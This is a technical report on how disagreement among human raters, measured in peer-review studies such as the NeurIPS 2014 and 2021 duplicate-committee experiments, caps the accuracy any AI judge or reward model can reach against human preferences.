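# What peer review reliability studies imply for the ceiling on AI preference evaluation

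## How disagreement between raters limits the measured accuracy of any judge

People often disagree when they judge the same open-ended work, such as an essay, a grant proposal or a chatbot's answer. Their disagreement limits how well any judge, human or machine, can score when tested against their verdicts. AI developers now face this limit when they test automatic judges against human preferences. Scientific peer review has produced unusually careful measurements of such disagreement, because conferences and funders have sometimes sent the same paper or proposal to separate sets of reviewers.

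Suppose ten people each read two chatbot answers to the same question, and seven prefer the first while three prefer the second. A judge that picks the majority's favourite will match a randomly chosen one of the ten 70% of the time. Without knowing whose verdict it has to match, no judge can do better on this pair, even with deeper knowledge and unlimited time, because the raters themselves disagree.

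An AI judge is a language model or reward model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Developers rely on such judges for tasks where no program can check the answer. A reward model gives each answer a number that predicts human preference, and developers use these numbers to train and compare language models. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice for hard-to-verify tasks. Much of the data behind these judges consists of preference labels, each recording that a rater preferred one answer to another.

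Researchers evaluate reward models mainly by accuracy on ranked pairs of outputs, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes. When humans supply the rankings, an accuracy of 75% could come from a mediocre judge on pairs where everyone agrees, or from a perfect judge on pairs where people disagree. Telling these apart requires knowing the accuracy ceiling, the best expected score against a set of human labels for a judge that knows the item but not who labelled it.

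### Scores, noise and the square root

Psychologists worked out the basic arithmetic for exam marks more than a century ago, in what became classical test theory. The theory splits every score into two parts:

score = shared quality + rater noise

Shared quality is the part of a rating on which raters from the same pool agree on average. Rater noise is the part particular to one rater on one item, which might come from a personal taste or a misread paragraph. The simplest version of the model assumes that the noise averages to zero, has the same spread for every item and is independent between raters. Shared quality may differ from true merit. If every reviewer in a pool favors long answers, length is part of shared quality, because averaging over those reviewers will not remove its effect.

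Single-rater reliability, or r1, is the correlation between two independent raters' scores of the same items. Under the model two raters have only shared quality in common, so r1 is also a share of variance:

r1 = variance of shared quality / (variance of shared quality + variance of rater noise)

*Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) states that an inter-rater reliability of 0.4 means that two ratings of the same manuscript correlate at 0.4 and that differences between manuscripts explain 40% of the variance in ratings.

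Suppose a judge reports shared quality exactly. The covariance between its score and a rater's score is the variance of shared quality, because the rater's noise is uncorrelated with shared quality. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of √r1. If r1 is 0.4, the perfect judge correlates with a single rater at 0.63, while two raters correlate with each other at only 0.4. The correlation between raters is lower because both scores contain noise, rather than just one.

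*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) cites correlations between grant reviewers that often fall between 0.2 and 0.4, and infers that this low reliability limits how well any external system, including a language model, can agree with reviewers. The inference is right, but the upper limit on correlation with one reviewer is the square root of the correlation between reviewers, which is easy to overlook. Here that limit is between 0.45 and 0.63, so a model could agree with a reviewer much better than a second reviewer does, and this would not indicate a problem.

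Averaging over raters raises the bound further. A panel is a group of raters whose scores someone averages or combines into one verdict. A panel of k raters has the same shared quality as a single rater, while its noise has only 1/k of the variance. Putting that into the expression for r1 gives panel reliability, rk, the correlation between the average scores of two independent panels of k raters:

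rk = k·r1 / (1 + (k − 1)·r1)

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, uses the reliability of a single rater to estimate rk, the reliability of a panel's average rating. A perfect judge's correlation with that average is √rk. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) applies the formula to three experts who rated 1,600 machine-written summaries for coherence. Single-rater reliability was 0.559, which gives a reliability of 0.792 for the panel of three and a ceiling of 0.890 on any judge's correlation with the panel's average.

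In real data, raters disagree more about some items than others, and the number of ratings often varies from item to item. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the ceiling without assuming equal noise. It defines the perfect predictor as the function of the item with the smallest expected squared error against the average rating, which is the expected average rating for that item. The ceiling is this predictor's correlation with the observed averages, and it equals the square root of the ratio of the predictor's variance to the variance of the averages. *Rho-Perfect* also shows that the square of this ceiling estimates the correlation between two independent evaluations of the same items, which makes the theory testable.

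Testing the formula properly requires items that two separate groups have rated. The famous case in peer review is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which twice sent a set of papers to two committees. Cumlin knew of no public dataset of ratings with two such rounds, so he and his colleagues' test is replaced here by the one reported under his name, which divided the raters of four existing datasets into halves. For one collection of speech clips, the squared ceiling was 0.798 and the correlation between the halves was 0.801. The corresponding figures were 0.734 and 0.728 for film ratings, and 0.499 and 0.502 for ratings of how arousing people found pieces of music. They differed most for a second speech collection, at 0.258 and 0.297. These results support the formula reasonably well, but halves of one rating exercise resemble each other more than two exercises run months apart would.

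When a model does badly, the ceiling helps show how much of the shortfall comes from disagreement between raters. Cumlin examined a model that predicts the sound quality of speech recordings. Over all the recordings, its correlation with human ratings was 0.873, against a ceiling of 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392 and the ceiling fell to 0.701. Disagreement between raters therefore accounts for some of the drop, but the model was still far below the ceiling.

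Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, reach the same bound for audio and video. They also show that the expected mean-squared error of any estimator cannot fall below the average variance of the votes divided by the number of votes per file. They take it as an axiom that the mean vote converges to the file's "true quality" as the number of votes grows. Few people would object to this for static on a telephone line, but it is a much bolder assumption for an essay or a research proposal. The formulas do not need the axiom, and they hold even if the mean vote converges to a measure of what is in fashion.

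Some rating tasks have a high ceiling. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 generated responses, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. The Spearman-Brown formula then predicts a reliability of 0.996 for the whole panel, which matches the figure the paper reports. The ceiling is practically 1, so inconsistency among the raters can explain very little of an AI judge's disagreement with the panel.

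### Choices between two answers

Preference labels contain choices and no scores, so the ceiling needs a derivation of its own. Take a pair of answers and let p be the share of raters in the pool who prefer the first. Two independent raters both pick the first answer with probability p², and both pick the second with probability (1 − p)². The average over all the pairs in a test, written E, is pairwise agreement:

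A = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

A judge that knows p for every pair does best by always naming the majority's favourite. It then matches a random rater with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so the accuracy ceiling is

C = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

Raters split seven to three on the pair. If the whole pool of raters would split the same way, two raters picked at random would agree 58% of the time, and the highest accuracy a judge could expect when scored against a random rater's choice would be 70%.

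Anyone who gives the same pairs to two raters can estimate A. Estimating C is harder, since it depends on how p varies from pair to pair, and few datasets have enough raters per pair to show that. But A alone confines C to a range:

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The left side holds because p² + (1 − p)² is the average of p and 1 − p, weighted by p and 1 − p, and an average cannot exceed the larger of its two numbers. For the right side, twice the agreement on a pair, minus one, equals (2m − 1)², where m is the larger of p and 1 − p. The average of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average, so averaging across pairs gives 2A − 1 ≥ (2C − 1)². Taking the square root and rearranging gives the upper limit.

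The upper limit above comes from work on nearest-neighbour classification. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart studied a classifier that gives each new case the label of its nearest neighbour among past cases. With enough past cases, the copied label behaves like a second, independent draw at the same point, much as a second rater's verdict does. The classifier's long-run error rate is therefore 2E[p(1 − p)], which is also the rate at which two raters disagree. This rate is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the error rate of the best possible classifier. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) proves this result of Cover and Hart's for all distributions. Writing 1 − A for the disagreement rate and 1 − C for R gives the upper limit.

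The ceiling is at its lower limit, which equals human agreement, when raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. Knowing the majority preference then gives a judge no advantage over a single rater, because both always match another rater on unanimous pairs and match one half the time on evenly split pairs. The ceiling reaches its upper limit when raters disagree to the same degree on every pair, because every pair then has a majority preference for the judge to know.

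The rate at which two raters agree is the lowest value that the ceiling on a judge's accuracy can take. Suppose two raters agree 63% of the time. If raters are unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the other 74%, the ceiling is also 63%. If they instead split about 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair, a judge that always picks the majority's choice scores 75.5%. With 73% agreement, the ceiling can be anywhere from 73% to 84%. So a judge that scores 70% where raters agree 63% of the time may be excellent or merely good at predicting what the majority prefers, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

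*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined texts that human coders had sorted into categories. It held out each of three coders in turn and compared language models with that coder. Agreement between model and coder fell sharply on texts that divided humans. If all texts were equally noisy, a disagreement between two coders would be chance and could not predict how well a model matches the third. So the texts must differ in how contentious they are, and the upper limit is too high for them. These were classification tasks, but preferences are probably no more uniform. As Viswanathan and colleagues point out, most prompts have many equally useful answers, and a rater's choice between two such answers is likely to be close to random.

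Evidence from chatbots supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed in only about a quarter of cases. An AI judge giving yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.755 against the most common label when only two of the five had chosen it, and 0.80 when three or four had. But the cases with only two votes for the top label are harder to judge and their labels are also less reliable, since a different group of five might easily have favoured another label.

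### From correlations to pairs

Peer review studies mostly report correlations between scores, and tests of AI judges mostly report accuracy on pairs. For normally distributed scores there is an exact conversion. Kendall's tau is the probability that two raters put a random pair of items in the same order, minus the probability that they put it in opposite orders. Greiner's relation, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) sets out, makes tau equal to (2/π)·arcsin(r) when the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r. Without ties the probability of agreement is (1 + tau)/2, and therefore

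two raters agree on a random pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r1)/π

The perfect judge correlates with a rater at √r1, so the same step gives its accuracy:

a perfect judge agrees with one rater with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√r1)/π

The table works both formulas for a range of reliabilities.

| Single-rater reliability (r1) | Perfect judge's correlation with one rater | Perfect judge's correlation with a panel of five | Two raters agree on a random pair | Perfect judge agrees with one rater |
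|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 56% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 63% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 70% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 80% | 85% |

Reviewers whose scores correlate weakly can still agree at an ordinary rate when they compare papers. At a correlation of 0.4, for example, they agree on which paper is better in 63% of random pairs of papers. The normal model behind this conversion also gives a single value for the ceiling within the range derived earlier. That ceiling is about 72% when two raters agree 63% of the time, and about 80% when they agree 73% of the time.

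The conversion assumes that someone draws the two items at random from the whole collection. People who build tests often select pairs with a clear winner, which raises both agreement and the ceiling, or seek out hard pairs, which lowers both. Scores on a five-point scale are also only roughly normal and produce ties. The formula is useful for converting results between the two literatures, but it should not replace a direct count of how often raters agree.

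### Why "irreducible" disagreement is relative

The gap between the ceiling and 100% accuracy, which writers on machine learning sometimes call irreducible error, is irreducible only while the number of raters, the amount of information about them and the question stay the same.

The number of raters is the easiest factor to change. On the seven-to-three pair, a judge that picks the more popular response matches one random rater 70% of the time. It matches the majority vote of five random raters 84% of the time, and of twenty-five raters 98% of the time. The score rises because a larger group's majority vote varies less, even though the judge is no better. Adding raters doesn't raise the score on an evenly split pair, because the majority is equally likely to favour either response.

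Information about the rater helps a judge when disagreement reflects settled differences between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot reveal whether it does. A fifty-fifty split is equally compatible with raters who are all torn and answer at random, two camps with firm and opposite opinions, and raters who all consider the answers tied but pick one because the form has no button for a tie. If there are two camps, a judge that knows which camp the rater belongs to can score 100%. If all the raters see a tie, adding the button would bring them into full agreement. Neither step helps if the raters are torn.

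Saravanan and colleagues also show how to measure how much disagreement comes from persistent differences between raters, by asking some raters the same question twice. The rate at which different raters disagree, minus the rate at which the same rater changes his answer, depends only on these differences. If different raters disagree on 40% of pairs and the same rater changes his answer on 15%, persistent differences account for 25 percentage points. The theorem assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of his first, given his views. A rater who remembers his first choice and repeats it would make persistent differences look larger than they are. The experiments use synthetic data built to match the theory, so they don't show how large these differences are for chatbot answers.

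The ceiling can also depend on how raters are asked to judge. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares two protocols for aesthetic judgments. Annotators' rank correlations with the group's consensus ranged from 0.714 to 0.870 when they scored one item at a time, and from 0.777 to 0.923 when they compared items in pairs. The ranges probably differ partly because people use scales differently. One annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparing two items cancels out a rater's general severity.

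Training can also reduce disagreement between raters. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, had 75 public health professors apply the scoring scale of the US National Institutes of Health. Those who first watched a short training video agreed with one another more than those who did not, whether they were experienced reviewers or novices. The professors scored short summary descriptions for which the right value on the scale was known, so the result shows that people can learn to use a scale in the same way. It is less clear whether training would also make them agree about the merits of a full proposal.

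A published ceiling can also be too high because it was estimated from very few raters. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a single-rater ceiling of 0.741 for comparisons of AI-generated graphic designs, based on the share of designers on the majority side in panels of five professionals. With five raters, that share can never be less than three fifths. Even if all five tossed coins, the larger side would hold 69% of the votes on average, though the true ceiling would be 50%. The figure of 0.741 is therefore closer to chance than it looks, and the true ceiling for those designs is probably lower. Agreement between two raters is not inflated in this way, so the range derived from A is the safer guide for small panels.

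*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same problem in emotion labelling and finds that an informal human ceiling changes substantially with the choice of estimator. The paper therefore accepts a claim that a classifier reaches some percentage of the ceiling only if the claim holds under the most conservative estimates. Otherwise, it reports an interval instead of a single figure.

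### Range restriction and validity

Reliability depends on the items as well as the raters. It is lower when the items are similar in quality, an effect called range restriction. If shared quality and rater noise have equal variance, r1 is 0.5. If the best and worst items are then discarded until the variance of shared quality is a quarter of what it was, r1 drops to 0.2, even though the raters are as careful as before.

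A value of r1 from one collection of items does not carry over to another with a wider or narrower spread of quality. In grant review, *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites a summary of seven earlier studies in which the reliability of several raters together ranged from 0.00 to 0.50. Several of these studies covered only a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%, and analyses of the full range gave better figures. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration in which a narrow subset of proposals is likely to yield an estimate of zero even when reliability over all proposals is adequate. Narrowing the range does not always have a large effect. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* attributes to it a 13% reduction in the reliability of supervisors' job performance ratings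 when researchers collected them on scales with several items, and finds no effect on ratings that employers collected for administrative purposes.

Reliability is the extent to which raters agree with each other, and validity is the extent to which their ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Ratings that are mostly noise cannot be valid, which is why psychologists say that validity presupposes reliability. But reliable ratings can still be invalid. If all the raters in a pool reward confident prose, they will agree closely and the formulas will give a high ceiling, but a judge that reaches it will have learned to recognise confident prose. Two pools can also each be reliable while measuring different things. In Narayanan's data, the panel averages of experts and crowdworkers were each reliable but hardly correlated with each other.

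## Two committees for the same papers: the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021

NeurIPS ran its two experiments in 2014, when it was called NIPS, and in 2021. Both times, the organisers randomly selected about a tenth of the submitted papers and had two committees review each one and decide whether to accept it. Computer scientists often publish at conferences instead of in journals, so these were real publication decisions and the reviewers had the usual reasons to be careful.

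### How the organisers divided the reviewers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the 2014 program and chose 170 of its 1,678 submissions for double review. They split the 1,474 reviewers into two halves at random. They split the 92 area chairs, senior researchers who each oversee reviewing for a batch of papers, partly by hand so that both halves had experts in every topic. Reviewing took three weeks, followed by two weeks of discussion, a week for authors to reply, two more weeks of discussion, and a week of teleconferences and final decisions (Lawrence, 2024, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*). Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning marginally above the threshold for acceptance. Area chairs saw these scores next to a second set that corrected for each reviewer's severity, and *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014) notes that they used both.

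The two committees were not entirely independent, because area chairs knew when they were handling a duplicate and the same two program chairs oversaw both. Four of the 170 papers dropped out before the process ended, leaving 166.

In 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues gave each selected paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, made a copy of the paper, and divided these people at random between the two copies (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). No senior area chair, the rank above area chair, handled both copies, and none of the committee members knew that a second copy existed. Each committee was a handful of people assembled for one paper, whereas in 2014 each was half of the conference.

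The authors knew that their papers had been duplicated. Shortly before the first reviews came out, the organisers asked them to answer each set of reviews independently. Some put more work into the copy they thought more likely to succeed, and for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher average score. Only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so commenting on only one copy can have caused very few split decisions. Authors who answered both sets of reviews but put more work into one may have caused more. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average, compared with 25.8% of other papers still under review, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that the authors' behaviour may explain the difference.

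In both years the conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it. The 2021 chairs made an exception when the other committee had found a fatal flaw, and they rejected four papers for this reason. The results below are based on the committees' recommendations before these rules were applied.

### Why 23% and 50% describe the same decisions

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
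| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by the first committee only | 21 | 107 |
| Accepted by the second committee only | 22 | 96 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected to split by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
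| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.575 before discussion, 0.586 after |

In 2021 the committees split on 203 papers. Dividing 203 by all 882 papers gives 23.0%. To get 50.6%, divide the same 203 by the number of acceptances. The committees issued 401 of these: two for each of the 99 papers that both accepted, and one for each of the 203 that only one accepted. If each committee accepts a share a of the papers and the two split on a share d, then

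share of accepted papers that the other committee rejects = d / 2a

A selective conference has a small a, so even a modest rate of disagreement affects a large share of the papers it accepts. The share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted is d / (2(1 − a)), or 14.9% in 2021. A rejected paper was therefore likely to be rejected again by a second committee, while an accepted paper had only an even chance of being accepted again.

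If both 2021 committees had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers, and each would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. Both figures were about 35% lower for the real committees. In 2014 the rate of split decisions was 31% lower than chance, but that estimate is imprecise because the experiment covered only 166 papers. The share of accepted papers that a second committee would also have accepted could plausibly lie anywhere between 38% and 64%. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that reviewing did not become clearly more or less consistent as submissions grew more than fivefold. The small drop in split decisions between the two experiments may not be real, because their count of 580 papers accepted by neither committee includes 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without these, the 2021 committees split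 on 26.6% of papers, slightly more than in 2014.

Raw agreement on decisions is a poor test for a judge when most papers are rejected. A judge that rejected every paper unread would have matched a 2021 committee 77.3% of the time, while a second committee matched the first 77.0% of the time. The range derived earlier for the accuracy ceiling also applies to yes-or-no decisions, and 77% agreement puts that ceiling between 77% and 87%. Even a judge that perfectly predicted how the whole pool of reviewers would divide on each paper could therefore beat blanket rejection by at most nine percentage points.

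Higher estimates of disagreement in 2014 circulated before the full table of results did. *The NIPS Experiment* (2014), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reported Eric Price's analysis that both committees accepted the same 16 or so papers and that a different committee would have rejected 57% of accepted papers. John Langford, writing in Communications of the ACM, called this share "arbitrariness" and put it at about 60%. With 43 split decisions, the committees would have had about 16 acceptances in common if each had accepted about 22.5% of the duplicated papers. They actually accepted 26% and had 22 acceptances in common, which puts the share at 49%.

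### Borderline papers and the acceptance threshold

Many split decisions were close calls. In 2021, area chairs could mark a decision as one that the organisers might bump up or down. The rate of split decisions falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if two kinds of split are counted as consistent: a rejection paired with an acceptance marked as one that could be bumped down, and an ordinary acceptance paired with a rejection marked as one that could be bumped up. Random decisions would also look more consistent under this looser definition, so the 16.0% is not comparable with the chance rate of 35.1%. The marks are imperfect too, because some area chairs changed a decision late without updating them.

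The organisers then showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews for papers on which the two had split, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. Respondents said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and conceded that the other committee was right in 7%. Few people change their minds in such a survey, and those who replied may have been the more diligent ones. But 24 papers were far from close calls, because each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

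Some of the comments described a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or close prior work, that one committee found and the other missed. These misses are rater noise, so a judge that caught every incorrect proof would lose a point whenever the committee it was scored against had overlooked one.

The 2021 committees disagreed most about which papers deserved a talk, the full oral presentation or short spotlight that NeurIPS gives its most promising papers. One committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for talks and the other recommended 25, but they agreed on only three. So 88.8% of these recommendations lacked the other committee's support, just 8% better than chance. Of the 54 recommendations, 26 were for papers that the other committee rejected. Range restriction probably contributes, since the best papers differ less from one another than papers in general do. Area chairs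 also consider factors besides the scores when they pick talks, including how broad an audience a paper might interest.

François (2015), in *Arbitrariness of peer review*, proposed that the conference could nearly eliminate arbitrary decisions by accepting more papers. In his simplest model, a share x of submissions meets basic standards. Each committee independently accepts each of these papers with probability y and rejects all the others. The acceptance rate is then xy, and the chance that a second committee rejects an accepted paper is 1 − y. From the early figures of 22.5% and 60% for these two quantities, he obtained y = 40% and x = 56%, with a 95% credible interval for x from 34% to 83%. The full table changes the estimate of x only slightly, to 52%. If a conference accepted every paper that met the standards, y would be 1 and committees would not disagree in this model.

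The 2021 data allow a check on this proposal. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that if the conference had also accepted every rejected paper that an area chair was willing to bump up, the acceptance rate would have risen to 34.4%, and the other committee would still have rejected 42.7% of the accepted papers. François's model, fitted to the actual 2021 decisions, gives x = 46% and predicts that the other committee would have rejected only 25%. A model in which quality varies continuously does much better. With normally distributed committee scores that have a correlation of 0.56, it reproduces the actual rate of split decisions and predicts 41% at the higher acceptance rate. There seems to be no natural gap between adequate and inadequate papers at which a conference could draw its line, so some papers will fall close to either side wherever it draws one.

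### The calibration model and a test of it

Reviewers use the same scale differently, and one reviewer's 6 may be another's 7. NIPS had corrected for this since at least 2002, and *reviewer calibration for nips* sets out the version that the organisers used in 2014. It splits each score into three parts:

score = paper quality + reviewer offset + remainder

Paper quality is the same for everyone who reviews the paper. Each reviewer has one offset, which applies to every paper they score and is positive if they are generous. The remainder is specific to one reviewer's view of one paper. The 2014 description calls paper quality "objective quality", but the data can show only that reviewers share it, so it corresponds to what this report calls shared quality.

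A typical reviewer scored about four papers, too few to pin down each offset separately. The model therefore assumes that all three parts follow normal distributions, which leaves only the mean score and three variances to estimate. Overlaps in the data identify the variances:

- Two reviewers' scores of the same paper have only paper quality in common, so their covariance estimates its variance.
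- One reviewer's scores of two different papers have only the offset in common, so their covariance estimates the variance of the offsets.
- The variance left over belongs to the remainder.

Maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed scores most probable, gave variances of 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for the remainder. Subtracting the estimated offset from a score gives a calibrated score, whose variance is 1.28 + 1.27 = 2.55. About half of that variance is particular to the reviewer. The organisers also simulated the conference 1,000 times with the fitted model and estimated each paper's chance of acceptance from how often it finished among the top scorers.

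Lawrence concludes that a score is roughly half subjective and half objective, and that the duplicated papers support this because the two committees' scores correlated at roughly 50%. But the two halves measure different things. The model's figure of 0.50 is a correlation between single reviewers, while the committees' figure of 0.55 is a correlation between averages of about three reviewers, and averaging should have removed much of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts

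r3 = 3 × 0.50 / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75

With 166 papers, an observed correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.65, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall. Using the raw scores, offsets included, lowers the prediction only to 0.72. Running the formula backwards from 0.55 gives a single-rater reliability of

r1 = 0.55 / (3 − 2 × 0.55) = 0.29

On this estimate about 70% of the variance in one reviewer's score is particular to that reviewer, rather than half.

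Reviewers on the same committee evidently agreed with one another more than reviewers on different committees did. The most likely reason is that they influenced each other. The organisers fitted the model to scores as of 6 September 2014, after both rounds of discussion, when reviewers had read their colleagues' opinions and could revise their own scores. If each reviewer had moved about a quarter of the way towards the committee's average, that would explain the entire gap. The averages would not have changed, so the committees would have agreed with each other no better than before. Reviewers' score revisions at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, show such movement more directly.

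An area chair might also have recruited reviewers with similar tastes. In that case, part of the model's estimate of paper quality would reflect the committee's shared tastes, and the correlation between two reviewers from different committees would be about 0.35 instead of 0.29. Late reviews were shorter and slightly less confident than on-time ones, but they are a weaker explanation because they should have reduced agreement within committees as well as between them.

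The 2021 experiment largely avoids both problems. *OpenReview NeurIPS 2021 Summary Report* (McCallum, Bok and Beygelzimer) states that reviewers could see each other's reviews only after the reviewing deadline, so discussion had little effect on the initial scores. The organisers also assigned the reviewers before dividing them between the copies, which should have made the two groups equally varied. The initial averages correlated at 0.575. With three reviewers per copy, this implies an r1 of 0.31, close to the 0.29 from 2014. The conference handled 37,284 reviews, or roughly 3.7 per copy, and if all of them had arrived in time for the initial averages, r1 would be 0.27. So a correlation of around 0.3 between single reviewers looks like a better estimate than 0.5.

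### What the correlations imply for choices between two papers

The conversion for normally distributed scores turns these correlations into choices between two randomly selected papers. The figures in the table are calculated from the initial 2021 correlation of 0.575, with three reviewers per committee, rather than counted directly from pairs of papers.

| Whose ordering the judge must match | Correlation between two of them | Two of them agree on a random pair | A perfect judge agrees with one of them |
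|---|---|---|---|
| A committee's average | 0.575 | 70% | 77% |
| A single reviewer | 0.31 | 60% | 69% |

With 3.7 reviewers per copy, the figures for a single reviewer drop to 59% and 67%. Using the correlation after discussion would raise the ceiling for a committee to 78%.

Researchers have since used the 2021 reviews as a human baseline for AI reviewers, and the table shows how much the choice of target matters. A judge that put 65% of pairs in the same order as a single reviewer would do better than a second reviewer and be within four points of the ceiling. If it instead matched a committee's average on 65% of pairs, it would do worse than a second committee and be 12 points below the ceiling.

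### Citations, and the authors' own rankings

A perfect judge in these calculations predicts what reviewers agree on, which may differ from scientific merit. In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence checked how the 2014 scores compared with later influence. They found 680 of the 1,264 papers that had not appeared at the conference, including 427 published in other venues. They compared each submission's average calibrated score with the logarithm of its citation count. The relationship looked strong across all the papers, but acceptance may itself attract citations, so they separated accepted and rejected papers. They found very little correlation among the accepted papers, while rejected papers with higher scores tended to collect slightly more citations.

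Range restriction explains part of the contrast. Keeping only the top quarter of a normal distribution halves the spread of scores, which would roughly halve a weak correlation, while keeping the bottom three quarters would reduce it by only about a quarter. But a correlation close to zero stays small even after doubling. Citations are also an uncertain measure of merit, since they depend on fashion and a paper's visibility too. Still, the result gives little reason to think that the scores could predict which accepted papers would matter most.

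Lawrence warns against treating consistency as the goal: "Inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". If every committee undervalued an unfamiliar method, they would all reject the same good papers, and this would count as a success in an experiment with two committees. When errors are inconsistent, those papers have a chance of being accepted at the next conference.

Co-authors, who know their papers best, also disagree about them. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked everyone with more than one submission to the 2021 conference to rank their own papers by scientific contribution. When two co-authors both ranked the same two papers without a tie, they disagreed about the order 32% of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had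 ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time.

Rastogi and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that each paper has a true quality, as many models of peer review assume, because authors ought to know that quality if anyone does. But authors have stakes that reviewers lack. A researcher who led one paper and helped with another may well prefer the first, so two co-authors who each led one of the papers could disagree even if one was clearly better. Authors also supplied only 35.5% of the rankings requested in the survey. And 68% agreement is well above chance, so co-authors do share some view of which paper is better. It is also higher than the 60% calculated for two reviewers, but the two figures are not comparable, because the survey's figure leaves out ties and papers by the same people are probably closer in quality than two papers drawn at random. With 68% agreement, the accuracy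 ceiling for a judge predicting one co-author's ranking of such a pair is between 68% and 80%.

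## Journals and grant panels: is the low agreement special to one conference?

Researchers have studied agreement among journal referees and grant reviewers since the 1960s, and most of their estimates are close to the correlation of about 0.3 between single NeurIPS reviewers. The low agreement at NeurIPS therefore probably isn't peculiar to a young field that had to recruit thousands of reviewers quickly.

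### Fresh reviewers for 150 grant proposals

Decades before the NeurIPS experiments, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon ran a similar one on grants, published as *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981). They took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The foundation had funded half of the proposals in each field and declined the rest. They sent the proposals to new reviewers, following the foundation's own procedure for reviews by mail.

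They concluded that a second, equally qualified group of reviewers would reverse 25% to 30% of the decisions. Coin tosses would have reversed 50%, because the foundation had funded half of these proposals. This fits their summary that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and its author, and about half on which reviewers it happened to get. They found no sign of bias in how the foundation's staff chose reviewers, so they attributed the reversals to real disagreement among qualified scientists. Jonathan Cole thought such disagreement was likely wherever proposals are at the cutting edge of a science.

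The reversal rate is similar to the 23% to 26% of split decisions at NeurIPS, but chance alone would have split only 35% to 38% of decisions there, so correlations make a fairer comparison. If scores are normally distributed and a funder accepts half of the proposals, two panels reach the same decision with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between their average scores. Reversal rates of 25% to 30% then imply a correlation between 0.59 and 0.71. Each proposal had about four reviewers, so r1 would be between 0.26 and 0.38. In *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1991), Domenic Cicchetti used the ratings themselves to calculate single-rater reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 for the same 150 proposals, which overlaps well with the range from the reversals.

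### Forty-eight studies of journals and conferences

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies that covered 19,443 manuscripts. These studies reported agreement in different ways, mostly with one of two statistics:

- The intraclass correlation estimates r1, usually counting differences in reviewers' severity as noise.
- Cohen's kappa applies to categories such as "accept" and "reject", and measures how far agreement exceeds chance as a share of the largest possible excess. It is usually lower than r1, because sorting scores into categories discards information.

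The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34 and the mean kappa was 0.17, but the two figures are closer than they look. If every reviewer recommends half of the manuscripts, kappa equals (2/π)·arcsin(r1), so a kappa of 0.17 corresponds to an r1 of about 0.26.

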